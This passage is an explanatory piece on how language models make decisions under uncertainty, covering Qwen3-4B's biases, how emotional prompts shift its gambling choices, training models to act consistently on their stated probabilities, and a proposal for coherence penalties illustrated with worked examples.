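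Most of the more detailed results come from Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, and they show which distortions remain after reasoning. The model strongly preferred a known 50% chance to an unknown one, even when nothing suggested that the unknown chance was worse. It also reversed the endowment effect, in which people ask more for something they own than they would pay to buy it. An assistant with this reversed habit might sell a user's mug for $9 and buy an identical one for $12. The separated procedure should therefore use the same kind of question for every good, rather than compare a selling price for one with a buying price for another.

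Emotional prompts still changed the model's choices. When Tak and colleagues told it to act out even mild fear, it never gambled. When told to act out anger, it gambled more, even when the sure sum was worth more. In one example of its reasoning, the model identified the gamble as having the higher expected value but avoided it because the user wanted it to show fear. It may therefore have been following an instruction rather than losing the ability to calculate. Steering the model by altering its internal activity had smaller, less reliable effects. A practical check is to add an anxious or angry remark unrelated to the user's values and see whether the recommendation changes.

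No published study appears to have tested the newest models on gambles over household goods. The closest recent tests, including those of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, used money. A reasoning model is a sensible first choice, but its results in gambles over money do not show that it will value goods as the user does.

### Training models to be coherent

Training can build the correction into a small model that runs on a user's own computer. Yamin and colleagues trained their six models to keep the probability each had originally reported and to choose the best action given that probability. When the three strongest models learned to write out the calculation, fewer than 2% of their decisions contradicted their own probabilities, provided the payoffs took a form seen in training. Asking the same three models to reason step by step, without this training, reduced the contradictions to between 5% and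 8%.

Training helped less reliably when the payoffs took an unfamiliar form, and three of the six trained models then made more errors than their untrained versions did when asked to reason. Training more clearly helped models notice missing costs, and those trained to give short answers were right 85% to 99.7% of the time on this task. The best system overall used one model to check whether the information was complete and another to decide the complete cases. None of this training made the original probabilities more accurate, because the models learned to act on their own estimates.

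*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes a more general method that penalises a model during training whenever its answers contradict one another. The method needs no human ratings or correct answers. The paper sets out the mathematics for three such penalties but does not train a model with them.

The first applies to probabilities. Suppose a model gives a parcel a 70% chance of arriving on time and a 40% chance of arriving late. It would then pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the parcel is on time and 40 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is late. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the model spends $1.10 to receive $1. The penalty is the guaranteed loss divided by the combined face value of the tickets, or $0.10 / $2 = 0.05.

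The second applies to choices between goods. Suppose a model makes these purchases:

| | Price of a box of eggs | Price of a mug | Purchase | Cost | Cost of the other day's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 1 box, 4 mugs | $9 | $6 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 4 boxes, 1 mug | $9 | $6 |

On each day, the model paid $9 for one basket when it could have had the other for $6. If more of each good is better, no fixed set of preferences explains both purchases. One measure of this inconsistency is how far the budgets would have to shrink to remove the contradiction. Here they would have to shrink to two thirds of their size, so the penalty is one third.

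The third penalty tests probabilities and preferences together, which is closest to what a gamble requires. The model divides a budget among assets that pay out in different circumstances, and the test checks whether one set of probabilities and one utility function could explain all its purchases. However, this version covers only money, so it could not yet test a model on a gamble that gives a watch in one case and eggs in another.

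Andrews says that coherence is not enough, because a perfectly coherent model can have terrible beliefs and goals. The shopping assistant is a milder example. If it values every good at its market price and always maximises expected price, it will never contradict itself and will receive no penalty, but it will recommend the box to a customer who asked for the mug.

A badly designed penalty could make this worse. An assistant that recommends the mug to one customer and the box to another may be serving both correctly, but a test that treated the two answers as one person's choices would count them as a contradiction. Andrews recommends giving the model a fixed role for each set of questions and checking consistency only within that role. For an assistant, each role should be a particular user, with that user's values.
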